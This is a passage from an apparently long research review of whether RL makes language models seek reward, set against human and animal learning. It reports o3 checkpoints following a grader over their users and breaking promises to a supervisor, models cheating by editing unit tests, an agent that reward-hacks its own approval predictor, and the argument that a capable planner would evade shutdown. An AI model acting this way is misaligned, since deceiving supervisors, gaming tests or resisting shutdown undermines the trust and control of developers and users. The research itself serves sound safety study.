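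Variety alone can't explain why training would favor reward-seeking. Trying to do what the user wants is also a single goal that applies to every task, so variety should help it too. The skill gap separates the two goals, and it comes from exercises where the grader rewards something the user would not want. On this reading, varied training should mostly produce general competence if the graders are accurate, but is dangerous if they are careless.

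Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* aims to make arguments of this kind testable by measurement. Teun van der Weij and six colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published it on 3 December 2026. The paper's framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it against several RL set-ups and models.

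A model's early behaviour in training may matter as much as variety. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which the strategies a model tries first can determine which ones it ends up with. Two models could then have the same RL and graders but end up with different motives. A developer might do more to prevent reward-seeking by shaping a model's habits before RL than by correcting them afterwards.

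### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

Some models openly reason about their graders. Højmark and colleagues report a case in which a user asked an o3 checkpoint, a version saved partway through training, for an odd number. Stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the checkpoint answered 4. In tests the team designed to bring out this behaviour, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about a grader in about 30% of transcripts and took actions aimed at one in about 40%. A model can act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down, so reading its reasoning is not enough to measure reward-seeking.

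The team instead defined reward-seeking as the degree to which changing those beliefs changes what the model does. They made two copies of a model and trained each on documents written as though a certain fact were true. In the documents for one copy, the grader preferred one style of code and another party, such as the users, preferred the opposite. The documents for the other copy swapped the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and measured how often each used a given style, f:

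Grader gap = rate of f (grader wants f, other party wants the opposite) − rate of f (grader wants the opposite, other party wants f)

If one copy uses f in 70% of its programs and the other in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points. The gap is positive when the model follows the grader and negative when it follows the other party. For most comparisons the team used log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that something happens to the probability that it doesn't. Log-odds let them combine styles that a model uses almost always or almost never with more evenly balanced ones.

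The documents include the other party's preference to rule out a more innocent explanation than reward-seeking. In early trials, they described only one party's preference, and models often inferred that everyone else shared it. For example, a model that the team had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too. If the documents described only the grader's preference, a model that tried to please its users could change its style just as a reward-seeker would.

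The researchers taught the preferences through documents rather than a prompt because models can recognise a test. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. Each copy was trained on about 4,600 documents for each party's preference, or about 9,200 in total, including news articles, company memos and academic papers. The documents described what each party liked but never how AI models responded, so that the models could not simply imitate what they read. The preferences were matters of taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks and which of two ways to build a list in Python.

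To check the method on models with known motives, the team trained versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python exercises, the method identified the right party every time. On the three other sets of tasks, it failed for the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attributed this to weak training of that version and to gpt-oss-120b's existing tendency to favour the grader.

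Redwood Research provided a more independent check with two models it had trained on programming exercises until they learned to cheat by editing the unit tests. The documents never mentioned this form of cheating. For the list-building style, the average grader gap was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the cheating version. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. These increases suggest that, besides teaching them to edit tests, the training made both models more responsive to what graders want. Redwood's researchers had separately judged that gpt-oss-120b took to reward-seeking faster than Kimi.

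The main experiment used four checkpoints from an RL run meant to improve o3's abilities, without safety training. The team trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three styles, six pairings of parties and two directions of preference, and tested them on 14 sets of programming tasks. The average gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the other party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Pairings without the grader changed much less, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more deferential to authority. The increase was clear on short Python exercises and weaker on longer ones from a standard programming benchmark.

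The researchers then applied the method to honesty. In one test, a model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, but then turns out to need the tool to finish the job. When the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the job and a leadership that wanted honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. With the preferences swapped, it did so 9% of the time. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%. The odds of breaking the promise were thus about 68 times as high when the grader rewarded finishing the job for the late checkpoint, but only about twice as high for the early one. A test that tempted the models to falsify regulatory reports gave similar results.

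The late checkpoint also broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. A simple drive to finish jobs could explain that rate but not the fall to 9%, because the documents that produced the fall described a leadership that wanted the job done. The checkpoint became honest when the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty. This makes the result more troubling in one respect, because a developer who saw only the honest behaviour could not know what it depended on.

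The experiment does not show why the checkpoint follows its grader. It might want approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its aims. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking, but the two could lead to very different behaviour once a model no longer expects a grader to affect it. Most of the tasks were short, so the results do not show how the trait would develop over months of real work. They also come from one RL run and from unreleased OpenAI versions without safety training.

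On 4 December 2026, vigji (2026) reported a first attempt to reproduce the result in another model, in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* The method showed no growth in reward-seeking in Olmo 3, an open model whose developer published versions from before and after RL with automatically checkable answers. The o3 team had warned that a negative result would be hard to interpret, because they had needed many rounds of adjustment to make their documents work. But if the Olmo result holds up, RL does not always increase reward-seeking, and whether it does may depend on the size of the skill gap, the variety of the training or the model's earlier habits.

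### What freezing preserves

Suppose a student learns to work only for marks. After she leaves school, other things reward her, such as a colleague's trust or a repair that holds, and her experience keeps changing what she wants. The old habit may fade, or she may come to care about the work itself. The habit may also grow stronger if she takes a job with sales targets.

A frozen model that learned to work for its grader can't unlearn this through later experience, as a person might. Even after a million tasks in which pleasing a grader achieved nothing, the trait would be as strong as it was at release.

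However, a fixed trait can produce very different behaviour. The late o3 checkpoint's readiness to follow the grader led it to break promises under one belief and to be honest under the other. The researchers changed those beliefs by changing the weights, but the stray text about even numbers in the prompt had a similar effect with the weights unchanged. A released model can encounter new claims about graders in anything it reads. How it behaves when it thinks no grader is present is a separate question.

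Only the developer can remove the trait, and training against it may fail. A model that seeks reward may respond to correction by learning what the grader now checks. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which training against deception carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. If the developer builds the next model on the old one's weights, that model may inherit the trait. In the shorter account of their study, Højmark and colleagues recommend looking for reward-seeking in checkpoints during training, not only after release.

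Most people do not make reward their main goal, even though hardly any AI system has trained in environments as varied as an ordinary human life. This seems at first to count against the theory that variety favours reward-seeking. The toy model offers a possible explanation, because the skill gap for people is usually small. Someone who thinks about the brain's reward signal does not get fed sooner than someone who thinks about food. The gap is larger when someone else measures performance, as with exams, sales targets and hospital waiting times, and in those settings people often learn to improve the measure at the expense of what it was meant to track. A model trained with a fallible grader is more like these people than like someone choosing between pizza and friends, except that the people can still unlearn the habit when they leave.

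## The view that only AI systems that keep learning resemble people

Turner treats people as evidence about reward learners in general, including language models. Byrnes thinks they are evidence mainly about a kind of AI that nobody has built yet. In his view, a person is a learning algorithm that is still running, while a released language model is the result of a learning algorithm that its developer has stopped. Human motives could then be a fair guide to future systems that learn as brains do, but a poor one to the chatbots of 2026.

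### A running learner and an imitator

Byrnes drew the underlying distinction in *Reward Is Not Enough*, a response to a paper by David Silver, Richard Sutton and others on reward as the source of intelligence. He complained that the paper conflated two ways reward can shape a system. Evolution acts on a species from outside, over generations, and no animal needs to contain anything like it. Dopamine acts inside an animal's brain while the animal is deciding what to do. RL on a language model is more like evolution in this respect, because it ends before the model is deployed.

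Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* outlines Byrnes's picture of the brain. One part learns from experience, starting from something like the random weights of a new network. The other is mostly hardwired and sets the goals and rewards that shape the learning. Byrnes traces every human desire, including compassion and the wish for justice, directly or indirectly to the hardwired part. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* he gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by planning ahead. If its reward were set to zero for every outcome, it would make random moves forever and would not start fighting for justice.

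A system that keeps learning may need several rewards. A songbird should find singing more rewarding the better it sounds. But a bird that sings badly most needs to practise, so when it chooses between practising and looking for food, practising should be more rewarding the worse it sings. Byrnes says evolution solved this by sending different reward signals to different parts of the brain. Some parts have to learn without reward, because if the fright of seeing a spider trained a camper's eyesight, he would learn to stop seeing spiders.

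Byrnes holds that language models get almost all their ability from imitation. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, argues that nothing in biology learns this way. A pretrained network predicts what a person would write next, and that prediction directly becomes its own writing. A person can predict the sounds a friend will make, but speaking requires sending commands to the larynx, and the prediction doesn't automatically produce those commands. Byrnes thinks current models behave fairly decently because they imitate people, who are mostly not ruthless.

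An agent that searches for whatever actions achieve its goal has no such example to follow. If its programmers reward it for making someone happy, it may drug them. If they punish lying, it may learn only to avoid getting caught. According to *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, programmers who worked with such agents before language models became dominant saw this kind of behaviour all the time.

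Byrnes takes human kindness as a sign that some reward function produces kindness, at least in human surroundings, rather than a sign that reward learners turn out kind by default. He thinks evolution found such a function in the form of social instincts, but nobody knows how to write it down.

Byrnes's division between learners and imitators is less clear than it was. One commenter objected that RL makes up a growing share of language-model training. Byrnes cites several papers to argue that RL still adds little to what models can do, but RL could change a model's motives considerably even if it adds little ability. The late o3 checkpoint followed its grader far more closely than the early one did, and imitation of people does not explain that difference.

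### Why the reward function would matter most

Programmers can choose what Byrnes calls the childhood environment of an AI that keeps learning, but not the world it enters afterwards. He compares them to parents, who often shape a child's behaviour while the child lives at home. The child then spends years in a distant city and finds that other habits fit better. As a starting point, he suggests mostly ignoring the childhood environment, because what the AI settles into will depend on the real world and on its innate disposition, above all its reward function.

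The learner with four buttons shows how early training can fade. After n presses of a button, the value it started with makes up this share of its current estimate:

(1 − α)ⁿ

With α at 0.1, the earlier estimate's weight falls to about 0.5% after fifty presses. From then on, the current estimate depends almost entirely on the rewards from those and later presses.

Fading of this kind affects only the actions that the learner keeps taking. Turner's raspberry agent stays out of the maze, so it never gets the blueberry that would correct its early preference. People also keep traits from childhood that later experience would not have taught them, such as an accent. The effects of good early training might last in an AI for similar reasons, if that training governs what the AI is willing to try or if the AI learns more slowly over time.

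Even so, continual learning changes what a developer can check. The developer of a frozen model can test the same policy that users will get, but a model that keeps learning may no longer follow the tested policy a year later, even though the rule that rewards it stays the same. Byrnes adds that the usual remedy of watching an agent, switching it off, and adjusting the reward will eventually fail, because a good enough planner will foresee being switched off and plan around it.

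He therefore wants a research field devoted to designing reward functions. RL researchers have worked mostly on how to maximise a reward function and much less on what it should contain. Existing ideas include rewarding curiosity and inferring a reward from what people do. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he imagines programmers who already have a powerful brain-like AI that is indifferent to human welfare. They ask him what code to put in, and he is still working on his answer.

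### The linear algebra test

All this sets people apart from language models only if the models cannot already learn in the relevant way while they work. They adapt to the text in front of them, and many products let them keep notes, but Byrnes thinks neither is a substitute for changing the weights. He points to AlphaZero, a program that went from random play to mastery of chess and Go by playing against itself. He also says that no set of notes could turn a 15-year-old into a 35-year-old expert without the twenty years of work in between.

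In Byrnes's main thought experiment, a developer trains a language model from scratch on text that contains no linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. Ideas in linear algebra build on one another. For example, understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication. The developer then puts linear algebra textbooks into the model's context window, the text it can read at one time, and asks difficult questions that the books do not answer directly. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, however long it reasoned in writing.

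He bases this on how these networks process text. A language model writes one token at a time, passing the text through a fixed stack of layers for each token. A layer can use what lower layers computed about earlier tokens, but not what higher layers computed. A model with 100 layers can therefore take at most 100 steps that depend on one another before it chooses a token, so it can't complete a longer chain of new concepts before then.

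Writing down a token lets the model start again at its first layer with new input. Over 10,000 tokens, a 100-layer model can take up to a million steps in sequence. But very little information gets through at each restart, because a token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a layer's internal state consists of thousands of numbers.

Alex Mallen, who developed the account of fitness-seekers, replied that a capable model could make good use of this route. After working out what a matrix is, the model could write itself a clear explanation. When it reads the explanation back, its early layers could form a rich representation of the idea, which the model stores and uses for every later token. Mallen argued that these stored activations serve much the same function for the next token as changed weights. RL could reward a model for writing explanations that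 suit its own early layers, trying several, and noticing when one hasn't helped. He conceded that current models are bad at this and that RL would be an inefficient way to teach it.

Byrnes answered that the notes are only more text. The textbooks presumably already say that a matrix is a kind of transformation, and the model did not understand them. Adding its own notes makes the textbook longer, and the model still has to understand it in one pass. A student's notes help her because her brain has changed in the weeks since she started. He says the notes would do her little good if she could send them back in time to herself before the course.

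Better writing can shorten a chain of reasoning, though, which is why some textbooks are easier than others. Suppose a model needs 60 of its 100 layers to understand eigenvectors from a standard textbook, leaving 40 for using the idea. If an analogy with something it already knows cuts the 60 to 20, 80 remain. Byrnes thinks no text could explain eigenvectors to such a model in one pass, while Mallen thinks a model in the near future might write such a text. Mallen also doubts that AI systems need to learn anything as deep as linear algebra on the job to automate AI research, since they already know the relevant fields from training.

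A real model comes close to the thought experiment. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a network with 13 billion weights that they trained on English text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers. They showed talkie and related models some short Python programs and asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. Nearly everything failed, and the successes were either single lines, such as adding two numbers, or small changes to a program in the examples. In the best case, talkie had seen a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus.

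Models with the same design did far better when the researchers trained them on web text, which contains code, as Byrnes would expect. But talkie is small by current standards, and it saw examples rather than a textbook. Nobody had trained it to write explanations for itself, which is the ability Mallen had in mind. Levine and colleagues also found that the old-text models improved slowly but steadily with scale, so the result doesn't settle what a much larger model could do.

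Byrnes also makes the broader claim that a frozen network can't learn how to learn by watching another learner. Some researchers have trained networks on records of an RL program improving at a task and found that the frozen network improves faster than the original program did. Byrnes thinks this is like watching a friend take twenty tries to beat a video game boss and then needing only two, because you have learned about that boss rather than how to learn. He wants the researchers to cut the records off before the program reaches its best play and check whether the network keeps improving beyond the level the records show.

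One of his readers tried something similar on a very small scale. They trained a network to imitate a standard method for choosing among options with unknown payouts, using games of 50 steps, and reported that it kept learning sensibly up to step 100 with its weights fixed. That method only has to keep counts and averages, which is much simpler than what a person learns over a twenty-year career. Still, the result shows that a network can adapt to rewards in its input without those rewards changing its weights.

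### New mathematics as a test

Byrnes cited the record of language models up to early 2026 as support. He thought they were very good at using concepts from their training data but bad at inventing new ones, and he said mathematicians seemed to agree that the models had not come up with useful new ways of framing problems. As long as people invent the concepts and models recombine them, he does not expect language models as we know them to get far beyond what people have written.

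The record since then has been much stronger. In February, Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) described a result about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had long assumed that one class of gluon interactions had zero probability at the simplest level of calculation. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 conjectured a formula for a special case in which the probability is not zero, and another OpenAI model proved the formula. AI has since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

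These results count against the claim that frozen models can only restate or lightly rearrange what people know. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim about concepts, because a proof can be new and extremely hard to find while using only ideas mathematicians already had. Byrnes could say that this is what happened each time, but he would then need to say in advance what would count as a new concept, or no result could prove him wrong. One reasonable standard would be that a model defines an idea of its own and relies on it through a long argument, and that mathematicians go on using the idea.

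A fair test also requires the weights to stay fixed while the model works, because a system that trains on its own proofs is learning in just the way Byrnes says is necessary. How the model finds its mistakes matters too. When a reader cited an earlier success to Byrnes, he pointed out that the system had relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, whereas people did mathematics for centuries without one. That is a good reason to doubt that the method will work in fields without a checker, but not to think that the model failed to understand the mathematics.

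### Notes instead of new weights

Most work is less demanding than developing a new branch of mathematics. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that for most practical purposes a model can learn on the job with fixed weights if it has a long context window and writes good notes. After each task, the model would add a few short memories to the text it always sees and save longer documentation to look up when needed. Coding assistants already do this in a rough form.

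The essay gives the example of a model that can read a million tokens at once and needs half of that for the task in hand. If it does ten tasks a day and keeps 1,000 tokens of memories from each, it fills the other half in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a successor, which would inherit the memories, compress them and carry on. A person can hold only around ten things in mind at once and has to move everything else into long-term memory by changing synapses. This might be unnecessary if a person's working memory were large enough to last a lifetime.

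The essay argues that current models write poor notes because it is hard to predict what information a fresh copy will lack. It proposes training note-writing with RL, by scoring later copies on how well they perform using an earlier copy's notes. The author had not tested the idea.

Byrnes answers arguments of this kind by imagining a man from 30,000 BC who has a database of laser-safety rules. The man can look up any fact about pulsed lasers but can't design anything, because he doesn't know what a laser is. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* similarly suggests that learning from context probably recombines representations a model already has, whereas changing the weights could form new ones. A modern model has far more concepts to draw on than the man does, because it was trained on a vast range of text. Notes about a company's filing system or a customer's preferences, for example,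 use concepts it learned in training.

A reader of the essay on ruthless AI raised with Byrnes the harder case of a group of clever adults who could read and write but remember nothing for longer than an hour. With obsessive note-taking, they might still invent things. If so, lasting change in the brain would matter less than Byrnes thinks. But they would still do real learning for an hour at a time, which he says a language model never does.

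People in the industry have also disagreed about how hard continual learning is to achieve. Transformer reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of it a huge problem that would take more than a few years to solve, and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it looked. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. If he meant that leading models would routinely update their weights from their own experience, that has not happened.

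### The engineering case for learning after release

Engineers have reasons to want AI systems to keep learning after release, whether or not this makes the systems more like people. Behdin and colleagues start from a definition that David Abel and colleagues proposed in 2023, which classes a problem as continual RL if "the best agents never stop learning". The best agents are those that score highest among the policies their learning rule can reach. An agent can stop learning if it finds a perfect policy, but when every policy within reach falls short somewhere, an agent that keeps adjusting can do better than one that settles on a single policy.

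Suppose a button pays 50 points for 1,000 presses and then starts paying 80. A frozen learner keeps expecting 50. A learner that takes the plain average of everything it has seen will expect only about 53 after another 100 presses, because each new payout moves the average less than the one before. A learner with its learning rate α fixed at 0.1 expects 77 after 22 presses. Abel and colleagues also found that a learner with a constant learning rate consistently beat one whose rate shrank towards zero in a simulated task that kept switching.

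Behdin and colleagues give four reasons why an agent's circumstances keep changing after release. The agent can change them, as when a recommendation system changes what its users like. Conditions also change for reasons outside the agent's control, such as the seasons or wear in a robot's joints. People may revise the goal when a regulation or a company's priorities change. Finally, some situations will be new. The paper cites Cursor's autocomplete and Lyft's driver matching as systems that already learn in use.

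They admit that many systems have no trustworthy measure of success to learn from after release. A home robot gets only occasional feedback, and a failing sensor can mislead it. They also consider the objection that a fixed policy is safer because engineers can test it thoroughly before release. They answer that a fixed policy works less well as the world changes, so it either becomes unsafe or needs people to step in.

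That answer is convincing for a robot arm with a worn joint. It is weaker for a system that might come to seek reward, because the proposed remedy is to keep giving it reward. "Best" in the definition means highest-scoring, so a system that learned to please its grader at its users' expense could count as best. Behdin and colleagues recommend the same arrangement that Byrnes fears, and their argument that it improves performance is not evidence about whether he is right.

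Their definition also doesn't require the weights to change. They accept that text in the context window could in principle count as a learning rule, and they leave open whether a limited window can handle long delays between action and reward.

### Weights, prompts and notes compared

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compares eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, over a series of stages in which something about the world changed. Two methods leave the weights alone. GEPA rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best, and ACE maintains a playbook of lessons. Four methods change all the weights, including SDFT, which teaches the model new answers while keeping it close to its previous version, and GRPO, a standard RL method that rewards correct answers. The last two compress information into small add-ons or temporary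 changes. They were fairly stable but taught the model little new.

| What changed | Learning through instructions or notes | Learning in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The task: tool use, then finance, then biology | GEPA gained almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of it during the biology stage | SDFT finished at or above its starting level on all three |
| Facts, in monthly copies of Wikipedia | GEPA learned the changed facts best but damaged the model's grasp of unchanged ones | GRPO learned some changes without that damage; SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell by half |
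| The stock market, from 2015 to 2020 | ACE fitted past years but failed on later ones | SDFT's accuracy on later years rose to about 62%; GRPO's fell |
| An email account that the model itself altered | An ACE playbook raised success on three-step jobs from 32.4% to 46.5% in a larger model | Imitating a stronger model's successes raised it from 0 to 40% |

The researchers conclude that prompts alone are not enough in most of these settings and that no method does well in all of them. GRPO performed worst where the reward was noisy. For example, whether a share price rises after a company files its annual report depends on much more than the report, so RL often reinforced the wrong answer.

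This supports Byrnes up to a point. Notes gave quick gains that often did not last, while changes to the weights could build up over time. But most of the tests used a small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and notes should work worst in that setting if Mallen and *Prosaic Continual Learning* are right. In the email jobs, which are closest to how people use agents, the playbook helped at every length.

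An AI system can keep learning without reward, although the two go together in people. SDFT, for example, changes the weights by training the model on answers. A score can also continue to shape a system whose weights never change, as in GEPA, which uses a score to decide which instructions to keep.

### Whether learning on the job needs reward

If notes and context can substitute for weight changes, today's models are already partly continual learners. They would still lack what makes people relevant to reward-seeking, which is continued change through reward. A model that writes down that a customer prefers short replies will probably give shorter replies next time because it has read the note. No reward has strengthened that tendency. A waiter who learns the same thing from tips has been changed by reward, and the change might also leave him keener on tips. Notes can still alter what a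 model aims at, but they would do so through their content.

Byrnes doubts that learning could get very far without some such pressure. He imagines millions of language models sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, and asks what they would need to develop new sciences, as humanity did. They would need some way to choose which new ideas to keep. In the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he argues that if the models kept whatever seemed right to them, their errors would accumulate. They would have to select ideas by whether they work, and over the centuries the effects of that selection would entirely replace the influence of pretraining.

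A system can select ideas by their results without a reward signal that adjusts its network. Scientists discard theories that fail their tests, and a model with fixed weights could do the same with its notes. If that is enough for the work people want done, AI could keep learning for years and still be a poor match for a person whom reward changes every day. Otherwise, developers will have a strong reason to let results change the weights. Comparing AI with people will then become more useful, at the same time as the choice of reward starts to matter most.

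## What reward-seeking does when reward stops or becomes uncertain

Suppose a button that has always paid 1 point now pays nothing. A learner that uses the V update from the four-button game still expects 1 point at first. If its learning rate α is 0.1, each unpaid press moves the estimate a tenth of the way to zero, so after n presses

V = (1 − 0.1)ⁿ = 0.9ⁿ

The learner's expected reward falls to about 0.35 points after 10 unrewarded presses and 0.10 after 22. By then the learner will prefer almost any other button that gives points. A network whose weights the developer froze just before the points stopped would still predict 1 point per press, however many times it pressed the button.

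Psychologists call the decline of a learned behaviour after its reward stops extinction. Even in a system that is still learning, extinction depends on the learning rule. Take the policy-gradient update, leave out the baseline b and set the reward r to zero:

θ ← θ + η × 0 × ∇ log π(a | s) = θ

The weights do not change, so the behaviour survives any number of unrewarded attempts. Subtracting a baseline b from the reward r can change this. If b is a running average of past rewards that starts at 1, the first unrewarded attempt gives r − b = −1, which makes the action less likely. This effect weakens as the average falls. But developers of language models often set b to the average reward for several attempts at the same problem. If eight attempts all earn 0, the average is also 0 and the weights again do not change. Leaving aside other terms that developers add to the update, such as a penalty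 for drifting from an earlier version, a language model in training could keep seeking reward from a grader that no longer gives any.

### Extinction and the return of old behaviour

The V update and the Rescorla–Wagner model, an influential 1972 theory of animal learning, both treat extinction as unlearning, in which each unrewarded trial removes part of what the animal learned until nothing is left. According to *The computational nature of memory modification*, researchers now widely reject this assumption because the old behaviour can come back. An animal that has stopped responding to a signal may respond again after a rest (spontaneous recovery), after it receives the original reward or shock without the signal (reinstatement), or after it returns to the place where it first learned (renewal).

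*Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* describes an experiment in which rats learned to fear a signal and then learned that it was now harmless. Separate groups waited between 0 and 14 days in their home cages before being tested again. The groups that waited longer showed more fear.

Behaviour that animals perform for reward follows a pattern similar to that of fear. *The Plasticity of Extinction*, a review of addiction research, covers animals that press a lever for food or cocaine. It concludes that extinction is active new learning that leaves the earlier learning in place. In *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery*, Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik (2026) study the return of extinguished actions in people. Resurgence is the return of an old action when the one that replaced it starts to bring less reward. For example, a man whose jokes stopped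 getting laughs may take up card tricks, then go back to the jokes when the tricks stop impressing people.

Much of what people learn from reward survives after the reward has gone, so they resemble frozen networks more than you would expect from the V update. Unlike frozen networks, people also learn when not to act on what they learned.

A frozen network can do something similar within a single conversation. Suppose an agent keeps trying to pass a test suite that never returns a result. After twenty attempts, it may conclude from the text in its context that nobody is running the tests, and stop trying. The next conversation starts from the same weights but without that text, so the agent tries again. This looks like spontaneous recovery, but it happens only because the record of the earlier attempts is gone, and a saved note could prevent it.

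Uncertain reward makes extinction slower. *Translational neuroscience measures of fear conditioning across development* reports that fear fades more slowly if the signal came before a shock only some of the time than if it always did. The V update predicts the opposite. A learner whose button gave 1 point on half of all presses expects 0.5, and its estimate falls to 0.10 after about 15 unrewarded presses, compared with 22 for a learner whose button gave a point every time.

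One explanation is that irregular reward makes it harder to notice when reward has ended. If a button has always given a reward, a single miss is a sign that something has changed. If it gave a reward half the time, five misses in a row would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If it gave a reward on one press in ten, twenty misses in a row would happen by chance about 12% of the time.

### Devaluation tests and habits

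Extinction experiments follow a learner as it finds out that reward has stopped, while a devaluation test measures how it uses what it already knows. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard version. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets worthless to the rat, either by letting it eat its fill or by pairing them with a drug that causes nausea. When the rat returns to the lever, it gets no pellets, because receiving them could teach it on the spot that pressing was no longer worthwhile.

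After moderate training, rats press a lever less for food they no longer want, and researchers call this behaviour goal-directed. After long training, they keep pressing even when they no longer want the food, and researchers call this a habit.

A rat in this test resembles a frozen network in that it has new information about the reward but receives no reward that could retrain it. The resemblance weakens as the test goes on because the rat, unlike the network, learns from not getting pellets.

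The distinction between goals and habits also applies to models that please their graders. One model may do so because it expects a score, and another because training left it with habits that happen to score well. If both learn that nobody will score their work, only the first has a reason to change. The late o3 checkpoint looked more like the first, since it changed its behavior when Højmark and colleagues changed its beliefs about what the grader wanted.

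Researchers have struggled to produce habits in people in the laboratory. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues had 31 people press keys for two kinds of snack, then gave each person enough of one snack to put them off it. People who had trained for three days kept pressing for the unwanted snack more than people who had trained for one. De Wit and colleagues later tried five times to show that extra training makes people's behaviour less flexible, and failed each time.

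In their first experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid unpleasant shocks to their wrists. A white rectangle on the left or right of the screen warned of a shock to the wrist on that side. One group practised with each signal twice and the other 33 times. The researchers then disconnected one wrist, told the students so, and gave them nine test trials without shocks. Students with a strong habit should have kept pressing to protect the disconnected wrist, but longer practice did not make students do this more. The other attempts used a loud noise in place of shocks, a computer task in which some outcomes lost their value, and two versions of Tricomi's experiment.

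Thirty-three trials is little practice compared with most habits. Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, moved the experiment onto people's phones. Participants could open an app whenever they liked, land a spaceship and dig for gold worth real money. On the third or tenth day, they received a message that their warehouse was full, so any more gold they found that day would be worth nothing, although each visit still had a small cost.

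Most visits stopped in every group, but the drop was smaller after longer training. The researchers' statistical estimates, converted into percentages, put the drop at about 88% after three days of training, and at about 77% and 72% in two groups that trained for ten days. However, a separate score of how far each person adapted was about the same after short and long training, averaging 0.47 and 0.45.

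Two more recent papers suggest that the tests are part of the difficulty. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) used a test in which responding starts to prevent the reward, and it did not reveal habits either. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that a weak devaluation can make goal-directed behaviour look like habit. Someone who still wants the snack a little will press for it, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that they are pressing automatically.

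These results suggest that people mostly stop working for a reward once they clearly understand that it has lost its value, at least when they learned the behaviour over a few days. The results provide little evidence about habits people have built up over decades.

### How people go on rewarding themselves

Parents reward children with smiles and praise for sharing their toys. Most of those children still share after they grow up and leave home. If extinction were the only process at work, they should gradually stop. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) propose that children learn to predict their caregivers' approval and then use the prediction as a reward of their own.

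They tested the idea in a simulation. An agent moves around a small grid with obstacles, and a caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 whenever it reaches a green square. Each step forward subtracts 0.045. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver leaves. An ordinary RL agent keeps learning and soon stops reaching the square, partly because steps forward are still penalized while the square now gives no reward.

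A second agent has an additional network that learns to predict the caregiver's rewards while the caregiver is there. The total reward it learns from is

U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ

Here Rₑ is reward from the environment, including the penalty for walking, Rₛ is the caregiver's reward, and Rᵢ is the agent's prediction of the caregiver's reward. P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards, so Rᵢ replaces Rₛ when the caregiver leaves. This agent kept reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. In another version, the caregiver rewarded the agent only when a second player reached the square, who could not get there until the agent moved a boulder. The agent kept helping the second player after the caregiver left.

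Freezing the weights would also have prevented the unlearning, so the researchers compared freezing with the internal reward on a harder task. They trained agents on grids with one obstacle and tested them on grids with five. A frozen agent had some success. An agent that kept learning from its internal reward did significantly better, and almost as well as one that still received the caregiver's actual rewards. Both methods preserve what the agent has learned, but the internal reward also helps it adapt that learning to new conditions.

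An internal reward can also go wrong. When the researchers gave the prediction network only a twelfth of the training data, the agent learned to exploit the network's errors. Its internal reward rose while its visits to the square declined, and it ended up walking in loops. This is reward hacking in which the agent exploits its own mistaken predictions of approval. The predictions improved with more experience of the caregiver, and each doubling of the number of rewards cut the error about tenfold.

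The simulation shows that this mechanism can work on a small grid, but it doesn't show that children use it. If they do, an adult who is kind when nobody is watching may still be receiving internal reward, and that reward may be sustaining the kindness. The adult's behaviour would then not be clear evidence that values can outlast the reward that formed them.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare their prediction network to the reward models that AI developers train on human ratings. But these reward models are usually separate programs that developers use only in training. A released language model may have its own internal representation of what a grader would approve of, which can guide its choices but can't change its weights.

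### What a reward-seeker might do after release

A released language model that wants reward on its current episode may not lose interest the way a rat loses interest in an empty lever. Language models don't usually see their scores while they work, even in training, so the model can't tell from a missing score whether it is in training or in use. It has to rely on other clues, such as how natural the user's request looks or what it has read about the developer's practices.

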